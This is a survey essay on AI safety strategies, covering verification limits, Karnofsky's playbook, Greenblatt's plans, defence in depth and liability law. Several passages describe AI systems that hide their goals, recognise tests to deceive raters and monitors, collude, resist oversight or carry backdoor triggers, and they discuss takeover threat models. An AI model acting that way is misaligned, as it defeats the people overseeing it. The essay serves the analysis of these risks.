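The theorem is correct, but it applies to all programs taken together, not to each one individually. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself considers powerful AI impossible to contain, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. Their own example of the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, shows the difference. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general, but mathematicians had already identified them for sizes up to four internal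 states when their paper appeared.

The definition of containment is also very strict, because it requires the guard to let through every harmless action. The theorem does not rule out a guard that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, even though such a guard will stop some harmless actions too. The filter on the water tank is a guard of this kind. It would work even if the network behind it were a superintelligence, provided that the filter adds nothing when no answer arrives within the minute and that the superintelligence has no other way of affecting the world. The second condition is the difficult one, and meeting it is a problem of physics and security rather than computability.

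*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways that nobody can predict. Such unpredictability would not rule out a guarantee either, because the filter limits what reaches the tank without predicting what the network will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues did consider restricting the programs. They accept that engineers can verify limited classes of program, such as train schedulers, but think this is useless for superintelligence, which would run on general-purpose programming languages and take in the state of the whole world. The point about languages is weak, because one can write a simple program in a general-purpose language. Their better argument is that a system restricted enough to check might be too weak to help with epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering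 and does not follow from the theorem.

### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build systems only from parts with proven properties, rather than train an arbitrary system and then check whether it is aligned. Above all, they argue, developers should make sure that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network does, because it has a finite number of layers and each performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply a "judge" function that accepts or rejects each output. A computer can therefore decide whether the network is aligned, as the judge defines it.

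This property is easy to lose. A language model writes text piece by piece, and nothing ensures that it ever produces the marker that ends the text, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But if they run the model in a loop, as they do to build an agent that works until it marks its task as finished, the whole system may again run forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or a mechanism inside the model, that forces every run into a final state.

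Melo and colleagues state that halting does not make a system aligned. It only makes the question of whether the system is aligned decidable, and the answer may still take too long to find. The tank's sensor reading fits into 7 bits, which give 128 combinations. A message of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, which give more than 10²⁴⁰ combinations, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any bad output with a harmless one. This avoids checking every input in advance, but someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm.

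Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a safety certificate for one finite system does not cover what the system becomes after it rewrites itself. He applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He accepts that one can verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate, and he regards such a system as narrow rather than general. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because any AI able to audit a general AI would itself be general and need an audit.

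This theorem, too, covers all self-modifying systems at once, but a developer could build one that installs a change only with a proof that it preserves safety. The system would have to reject some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita says such methods sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. So he and the advocates of proof agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about whether such a restricted system would still be worth having. His argument about a regress of supervisors is less convincing if the AI has to supply the proof itself, because the program that checks the proof can be short and simple. But an AI that may change only with a proof could fall behind a rival that changes freely.

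### How long a check can take

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it in general even for a fixed target, and that guaranteeing it for individual systems would not make society safe. He supports the second claim with results on how the work of verification grows with the size of the system.

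ReLUs are simple units in a neural network that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Katz and others showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks of ReLUs is NP-complete. Every known method for NP-complete problems becomes impractically slow on some large cases, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) studied transformers in which each attention step uses a single position in the text. According to Großmann, they showed that verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This rules out a fast general method, and the conclusion does not depend on any unproven assumption. But commercial language models blend information from many positions, so the result does not apply to them directly.

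Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines several such results into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only moderately with the system's size. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties, but not all three, for systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. Undecidability matters only for systems that can carry out any computation. Deployed language models have limited context windows and numerical precision, so Agarwal treats NP-hardness as the obstacle for them.

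Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a program that receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than some threshold. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A program with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but they give the same answer unless *x* lies between 0.04 and 0.06. They therefore give the same results on tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a sound verifier that relies on those tests has to reject both. Adding more tests narrows the gaps between tested values but never closes them all.

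One test at 0.05 would separate the two programs, though, and a verifier that could read the threshold in the code would need no tests. The proof works because the boundary between aligned and misaligned is set after the tests are chosen, and the verifier can learn only from tests. With today's large neural networks, engineers can read every parameter but do not know what to look for, so they are not much better off than a verifier limited to tests. This limitation comes from how developers build these networks, and a system with a more readable design might not have it.

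Completeness is the safest of the three properties for a verifier to give up. A sound, fast verifier that rejects many good systems would still stop every bad one, and developers would have a reason to build systems it can approve. Agarwal names an existing tool that works this way for neural networks with a limited range of inputs.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that aligning AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Its central complexity result is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for sufficiently flexible systems. The proof turns a logical formula into an AI that is safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast way to check safety would also be a fast way to check whether a formula is always true, and nobody has found one.

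Yao says that the result also applies to systems that may make a few errors, and that no sufficiently complex system can reach a tolerance of one error in a billion. This seems backwards because, by Yao's account, the result holds only for tolerances below roughly 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* measures the system's complexity. Once *m* reaches 30, that limit is below one in a billion, so the theorem no longer covers that tolerance. The paper's claim that safe systems make up a vanishing share of possible systems is also hard to reconcile with its own simulation, in which 0.372% of 50,000 random systems met a hazard limit of 1%. A computer check of the main theorems was still in progress when the paper appeared.

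Yao argues that worst-case results matter in practice because a capable AI with the wrong goals will look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input. But the complexity theorems are about the system that is hardest to check, and a developer can build a different one. Yao lists limiting the power of AI systems as a way to keep verification feasible, and Großmann agrees that the results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

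Monitoring a system while it runs has similar limits. Großmann reports a 2026 proof by Ball and others that, for some specially constructed language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof does not show that this is true of ordinary models. A monitor can also miss a kind of harm its designers did not foresee, or detect harm too late to prevent it. Monitoring can therefore reduce risk without guaranteeing safety.

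### Wrong specifications and wrong models

A correct proof shows that a system meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. A controller that never adds water satisfies the tank's specification, yet the tank runs dry. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a precise definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit nobody has. Engineers can use a substitute that is easier to measure, but it may stop tracking harm when a powerful system optimises for it, even if it tracks harm well in normal conditions.

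Großmann's first claim is more fundamental, because he doubts that there is a fixed target to specify. People's values conflict and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. Circumstances can change too. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, which looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding. Other researchers have proposed aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that people don't have to agree on values first. Großmann finds this more plausible, but says that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

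This matters less for extinction than for the everyday conduct of AI. People who disagree about free speech can agree that an AI should not release a pathogen. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can add up in unexpected ways. Any list of forbidden outcomes would probably be incomplete, as he argues, but a system that provably avoids those on it would still be much safer than one without that guarantee.

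Errors in the world model cause problems even in narrow applications. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* includes a certificate for how much small edits to a text can change the software's numerical representation of it, which is valid whenever a certain inequality holds. In a trial on questions from a standard benchmark, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to be difficult. The mathematics was sound, but it gave no guarantee for most of those short queries because the inequality did not hold.

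*CAGE* shows that two valid certificates can also fail in combination. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to approve payments of up to 100 units. The amount it reads may be up to 5 units too low, and it may have mistaken the type of account, in which case the real limit is 92. For a reading of 90, a certificate that covers only errors in the amount gives a maximum payment of 95, below the limit of 100. A certificate that covers only errors in the account type gives a payment of 90, below the limit of 92. With both errors, the payment can be 95, which exceeds the limit of 92. A verifier therefore has to check the errors jointly, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible errors.

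### Many safe systems together

Großmann's third claim is that safety does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Two pumps may each respect the limit of a shared pipe and still burst it when they run at the same time. He describes predictive policing software that sends more officers to an area, records more crime there because more officers are looking, and then sends even more. He also cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and others, in which organisations of several AI agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they do not fully test the claim.

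In principle, a world model could include the other systems. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which would include those that arise through other AIs. But the engineers would then have to model systems that belong to competitors or do not exist yet.

Großmann concludes that people should not treat alignment as a problem to solve once and for all, and he criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until it is solved. If he is right, such a halt would never end. He would prefer that society continuously monitor AI's effects and make its institutions more resilient. That approach is more useful against harms that develop slowly enough to correct than against a sudden loss of control, where a proof of safety before deployment would be most valuable.

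### Misuse of an aligned system

A proof that an AI obeys its operator does not prevent misuse, and a reliable AI even makes misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is much better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, while an aligned one would give its operators more power than any existing technology does, and they could use it to set up a dictatorship.

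They treat this as a trade-off whose size depends on circumstances. Suppose, for illustration, that a new alignment method cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 2% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 8%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 22% to 10%. If the method instead cuts the risk of a takeover from 4% to 1%, the same increase in misuse risk raises the total from about 7% to 9%. People who disagree about how likely misalignment is may therefore disagree about whether better alignment makes the world safer.

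Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, but many current techniques plausibly do. Guarantees can help if they constrain the operator as well as the machine. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens protects people from its owner. General-purpose assistants are harder to restrict this way. Großmann cites a 2026 model by Mattsson and others in which an AI that cannot tell honest users from malicious ones must either help both or withhold something from both.

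Somebody also has to write the specification, and whoever controls it can decide what the AI may do, and for whom. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think reducing the risk of misuse depends especially on good governance, along with technical methods that make AI systems robust and keep them under control.

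## The case that partial measures add up

Supporters of a halt do not expect governments to agree to one soon, and proofs of safety so far cover only narrow systems. Many people who worry about existential risk therefore work on measures that do not guarantee safety, such as better training methods, outside audits and stronger computer security. They argue that several of these together could remove most of the risk, even if each is flawed.

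### Karnofsky's playbook

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says he has a playbook rather than a plan for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A plan suits situations, such as starting a company, in which people fail by default and succeed only by reaching several difficult goals. A playbook is a set of measures, each of which can help even if people neglect the rest. Even limited success with one measure improves the odds a little, and greater success improves them more.

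Karnofsky lists four kinds of measure:

| Measure | A small success | A large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training gives AIs fewer chances to score well by deceiving their supervisors | A cheap method that still works on AIs far more capable than people |
| Standards and monitoring | Several leading companies adopt a loose, voluntary standard | Governments enforce a stricter one at home and abroad |
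| A careful AI company | It pays for safety research and sets practices that others copy | It gains a lead of several months and has its AIs spend it on alignment research |
| Information security | Even a state finds it hard and slow to steal a powerful AI | An environment that can hold misaligned AIs more capable than people (he calls this far-fetched) |

The standards could start weak and grow stronger. Karnofsky imagines a voluntary rule for AIs that seem able to copy themselves and survive on their own. A company would not release such an AI, or train a much larger one, until outside experts had tested its security and the company had publicly explained why it believed the AI was aligned. Companies could choose a lenient auditor, and a company that abandoned the rule would only have to announce it. Karnofsky still expects holdouts to have more trouble attracting staff and customers,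 and he thinks anyone who found a good alignment method could earn a great deal from it. Governments tend to copy what already works and hire the people who run it, so the voluntary rule could become the basis of a law. Even without a treaty, the United States might then press other countries to comply, for example by threatening sanctions.

The measures can also strengthen one another. If researchers caught an AI behaving perfectly while looking for a chance to misbehave undetected, they would have a much better argument for strict standards. A careful company can use a lead of several months only if nobody steals its models.

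Karnofsky has the most doubts about helping a careful company. Its leaders can always argue that they need to move fast today to do good later, and he knows no foolproof way to tell whether they mean it. He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics think such companies make the race worse, which is one of several ways a partial measure might backfire.

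### Survival without exceptional competence

The playbook makes sense only if humanity already has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover. Karnofsky thinks it does, and puts that chance above 10% even if the field working on the problem stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He expects society to handle AI badly, with unreliable alignment methods, standards that companies can game, and reckless people in even the best laboratories, but he thinks flawed safeguards could still prevent a takeover.

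The path to survival that he has in mind runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build AIs about as capable as people. Aligning these may turn out to be easy, especially if training rarely rewards deception, and companies have commercial reasons to make training accurate anyway.
2. Because alignment is cheap, aligned AIs soon far outnumber misaligned ones.
3. The aligned AIs work on alignment, look for dangerous behaviour in other systems and help to monitor developers.
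4. They find either an alignment method that works on much stronger AIs or evidence of danger so clear that governments restrict the careless developers.

Karnofsky discusses three ways this could go wrong. AIs might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has aligned human-level ones to help. Even human-level AIs might have ambitious goals that nobody intended. Or a few misaligned AIs might do more damage than many aligned ones can prevent. He considers each less than 50% likely, but it could still be likely that at least one occurs. If each had a 40% chance, independently of the others, there would be only a 22% chance of avoiding all three. Any one of them would make survival harder, though not impossible.

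Karnofsky's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about how likely humanity is to survive without further measures. Suppose three measures each double the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is 50% without them, it rises to 89% with all three. If it is 0.1%, it rises to 0.8%. Someone who believes the starting probability is 0.1% has good reason to look for something that changes the whole situation, such as a treaty, whereas someone who believes it is near 50% should pursue as many modest improvements as possible.

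### Greenblatt's five plans

Political will is one thing that decides how good the starting position is. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort at all:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | Spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly |
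| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of two to nine months on misalignment |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AIs |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to raise political will |

In Plan C, the company would use its lead to reach a "handoff", the point at which developers let AIs take over the safety work, but it would have to do this quickly and perhaps clumsily. The team in Plan D would also prepare for a handoff, hoping the AIs can plausibly be trusted by then.

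Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These numbers are one researcher's judgment. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in forecasting AI developments in 2025. That is a reason to take him seriously on the pace of AI, but a one-year contest cannot test a forecast of takeover.

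If Greenblatt is right, political will matters a great deal, because every percentage point of probability that campaigners move from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points. Yet he thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The value of preparing for a situation depends on both how likely it is and how much the preparation helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, while Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and carries a 40% risk. Halving the risk under Plan A would then lower the overall risk by less than 0.2 points, while halving it under Plan D would lower it by 8 points.

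People who work on such plans can get used to a large remaining risk. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a researcher who had presented such a plan admits he lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of takeover is. It had seemed low because his own estimate used to be much higher and he spent so much time arguing with more pessimistic people.

### Four survival stories

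Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to calculate the overall risk from the chances of separate routes to safety. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years and find four main answers:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would lead to such an AI.
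- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these AIs do want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see serious difficulties with each. AI has kept improving with more money and computing power, and even human-level AIs could be dangerous if millions of them ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban would have to hold even though every country and company has an interest in breaking it. Powerful AIs might compete with people for resources or resist human attempts to control them. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, which would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

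Humanity needs only one of the stories to come true. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head ends the game and saves everyone. The probability of doom is the probability of four tails:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(no alignment) × P(no oversight)

Each factor assumes that the stories before it have already failed. "Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's control over their own lives. It excludes a future in which AIs hold political power but leave people largely free. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people:

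| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplication magnifies disagreement. The pessimist considers each story nine times less likely than the strong optimist does, but considers doom 6,561 times more likely. Someone who gives every story a chance between 5% and 25% ends up with a probability of doom anywhere from 32% to 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

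They use the method to argue against complacency. Suppose you are 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will stop dangerous AI from ever appearing. To keep the probability of doom under 5%, you must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if it did appear. They doubt that anyone can justify that much confidence at every stage, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.

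The same arithmetic supports partial measures. If the pessimist found ways to raise the chance of each story from 10% to 30%, even without knowing in advance which would come true, each would still probably fail, but the probability of doom would fall from 66% to 24%.

This calculation is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities in it. Oversight matters only if alignment has failed, and an AI with the wrong goals may fight the people overseeing it. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between AIs and humans is a problem for both stories. If the moderate optimist lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 20% for this reason, the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 10%.

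### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call the use of several overlapping protections defence in depth. In the "Swiss cheese" model, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed the idea for AI. They show how much it depends on the protections failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

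Real safeguards lie somewhere in between. Take four that each fail 30% of the time. If they are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. Now add a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, one event or flaw that defeats all four at once. The probability that nothing works is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 10.7%. Almost all the remaining risk now comes from the common cause, which changes what is worth improving:

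| | Independent safeguards | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Four safeguards that each fail 30% of the time | 0.81% | 10.7% |
| One of them improved to fail 15% of the time | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| A fifth safeguard added | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| The common cause halved to 5% | | 5.8% |

Halving one safeguard's failure rate halves the risk if the safeguards are independent, but barely helps if they share a weakness. If a common cause has a 10% chance of defeating every safeguard, adding more cannot bring the total risk below 10%. The four safeguards are still worth having, because a single safeguard with the same common cause would leave a risk of 37%.

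A single cause can make several safeguards fail together. An AI that recognises tests and hides its goals could pass a safety examination and deceive both human raters and an AI monitor. A thief who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters and access controls. A company losing the race might cut all its safety work in the same month.

One laboratory's plan shows how this problem can arise. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog propose to audit a model during training with many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again until the model appears well aligned. Suppose that half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and that the audits catch 90% of these. About 9% of the models that pass will then be misaligned. If nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, the figure rises to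 47%, because the developers keep discarding faulty models until one has a fault that the audits miss. The plan partly allows for this, because the researchers would change course if attempts kept failing in the same way.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask how far this problem affects current alignment research. They compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers.
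- **AI feedback** has another AI rate the answers according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger AI, in the hope that the student turns out better than the teacher.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
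- **Scientist AI**, proposed by Bengio and others, is a system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may refuse to accept the alignment tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. AIs may learn to deceive early in training, or collude with one another. A model may show "emergent misalignment", as when training it to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, an AI may learn the wrong thing from its safety training and behave differently in new situations.

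In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. A question mark means Dung and Mai are unsure or that their own table and text disagree.

| | High tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
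| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | ? | ? | no | no | yes |

The cheapest techniques also share the most weaknesses. Human feedback has five, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same five, so a developer who combines all three may gain much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they clearly share is that the AI may learn the wrong lesson. But nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model, and it may be expensive. Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses in the table, but it would probably be less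 capable for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects should develop it because private companies would fear falling behind.

They also recommend often favouring a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from existing safeguards. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 30% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 30% of the time, but independently, reduces the chance that both fail to 9%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but always when the first one does, reduces it to 10%.

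Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own reasoning about each technique. A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques with the same weakness could still catch different cases. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and legal controls, which work differently from training and may fail at different times. But Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which several techniques did fail together. Hubinger and others gave a language model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against deliberate attacks did not remove the behaviour, even in combination.

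### Resilience

The safeguards so far mostly act on the AI or its developer, but others could act later, by making society harder to damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, like electricity or the internet, and regard a takeover by superintelligence as speculative. They therefore reject the search for one preventive solution and want governments to build resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep functioning.

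They particularly oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. Training gets cheaper every year, so they think such limits would become harder to enforce and more intrusive. They also think limits would create single points of failure. If most software relies on a few models, one flaw exposes all of it, which is a common-cause failure across society. Computer worms in the 2000s could spread in a similar way through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. They would rather have many defences close to where harm occurs. Restrictions on dangerous biological materials, for example, work whether or not a terrorist has had help from an AI.

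Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept Greenblatt's percentages or the survival-story calculation as a basis for policy, because the numbers are not based on past cases or a precise model. They prefer policies that help under many different assumptions, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their standard works well for inexpensive measures that almost everyone can support. It helps less when measures conflict, because policymakers must then decide which danger worries them more, even if they never write down a number.

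The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they also discuss why governments have been slow to invest in resilience. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who does not really agree with the essay, says it contrasts one big intervention with many little ones. In his summary, the objections to big interventions are that they restrict people because of harms that have not happened yet, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

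Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, want adaptation to complement controls on AI rather than replace them. Even when training is so cheap that nobody can control every developer, society can still step in at three later points. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and courts can punish attackers.
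- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff and limit how many of them can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the criminals stole.

Improvements at these stages multiply, so their combined effect can be large even if none of them works well alone. If criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $50 million, the expected loss is $500 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success reduces the expected loss to $62.5 million, an eighth of the original.

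### Failures that leave no time to adapt

Adaptation works best when people survive their early failures and learn from them. Speed limits and road safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but only after many collisions. Extinction has no remedy, so only avoidance and defence remain, and they have to work before the harm occurs. The objection from the point of no return applies here too, because if an AI hides its goals until nobody can stop it, people may not survive its first visible failure.

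How much this matters depends on the share of failures that are survivable. Suppose society needs to see five serious failures of some kind before it learns to prevent them. If 1% of such failures are irrecoverable, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving all five. If 20% are, the chance is only 33%. A society that learned from its first failure would have an 80% chance of surviving even at the 20% rate, so faster learning helps a great deal as long as some failures are survivable.

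Narayanan and Kapoor think AI failures will usually be caught and corrected while they are still small. They argue that a robot that stole because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anybody trusted it with more important decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first, so a series of small, correctable failures is weak evidence that later ones will be small. The reply still supports investment in defence, because attackers will have better AI too.

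Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures for resilience, such as promoting competition and letting anyone download powerful models, could also make a superintelligence more dangerous. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be possible with competition policy, but nobody can take back a model once people around the world have copied it.

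Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. It took decades, for example, to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also accept that some damage may be permanent even if society falls behind only briefly. They see more room to adapt where people lose control gradually, by replacing company directors, officials and military commanders with AIs that seem more efficient. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, and agencies could remove AIs that decide badly, much as competition authorities overrule companies. But the agencies would need enough power to overrule the AIs and staff who can still judge their work, so they would have to be in place before society depended too heavily on AIs.

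## The case for changing developers' incentives

Most of the measures described so far require a developer to spend money or time, or to accept worse performance, and many of the people they protect are not its customers. A good alignment method doesn't help if companies find it too expensive to use. Some lawyers and economists therefore want to make carelessness more expensive or caution less expensive, and often leave companies to find the best methods. This approach cannot guarantee safety, because a developer with good incentives may still misjudge its system.

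### Harms too large to pay for

If liability made developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, including harm to strangers, the hazard externality would disappear, and developers would weigh each precaution as society does.

Liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone who owns $30,000 loses everything whether he causes $30,000 of damage or $100,000, so liability gives him no added reason to avoid the larger harm.

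Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $6 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion harm by one percentage point. The expected harm to society falls by $100 billion, far more than the precaution costs. But the developer can pay at most $500 billion in damages, so its expected savings are only 1% of that, or $5 billion. Because this is less than the $6 billion cost, the developer doesn't take the precaution.

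Judgment-proof companies also take up activities they should leave alone. If releasing a system would earn the same developer $20 billion and carry a 2% chance of the $10 trillion harm, the expected harm would be $200 billion. The developer would expect to pay only $10 billion, so it would go ahead.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the $6 billion precaution lowers the chance of the harm from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, taking it saves the developer an expected $5 billion, as before. Under negligence, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay 3% of $500 billion, or $15 billion, while one that takes it owes nothing, so the developer will spend the $6 billion. Shavell proves more generally that negligence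 gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does.

A court can apply a negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and for advanced AI there is often no agreed answer. The rule also lets a developer who takes proper care ignore the risk that remains, so it does not discourage developers from building systems that are too dangerous even with every precaution.

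### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston Law Center, wants liability to cover catastrophes that no company could pay for. In Noema he argues that a company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt whatever the court awarded, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. Extinction would remove liability, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so a precaution against extinction would not bring even the $5 billion saving in the example.

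Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to "pull forward" the missing liability. Tort law is the law of compensation for harm. Weil would have courts add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when an AI causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

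1. A flaw gives a model a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion harm. The expected harm is $1 billion.
2. The same flaw has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident, which the developer could pay for.
3. If a court would add $20 billion to the compensation for that accident, the developer expects to pay 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion.

The developer now has a reason to fix the flaw before anything happens, provided it knows about the damages in advance. Weil therefore wants lawmakers to announce these damages before the first suitable case.

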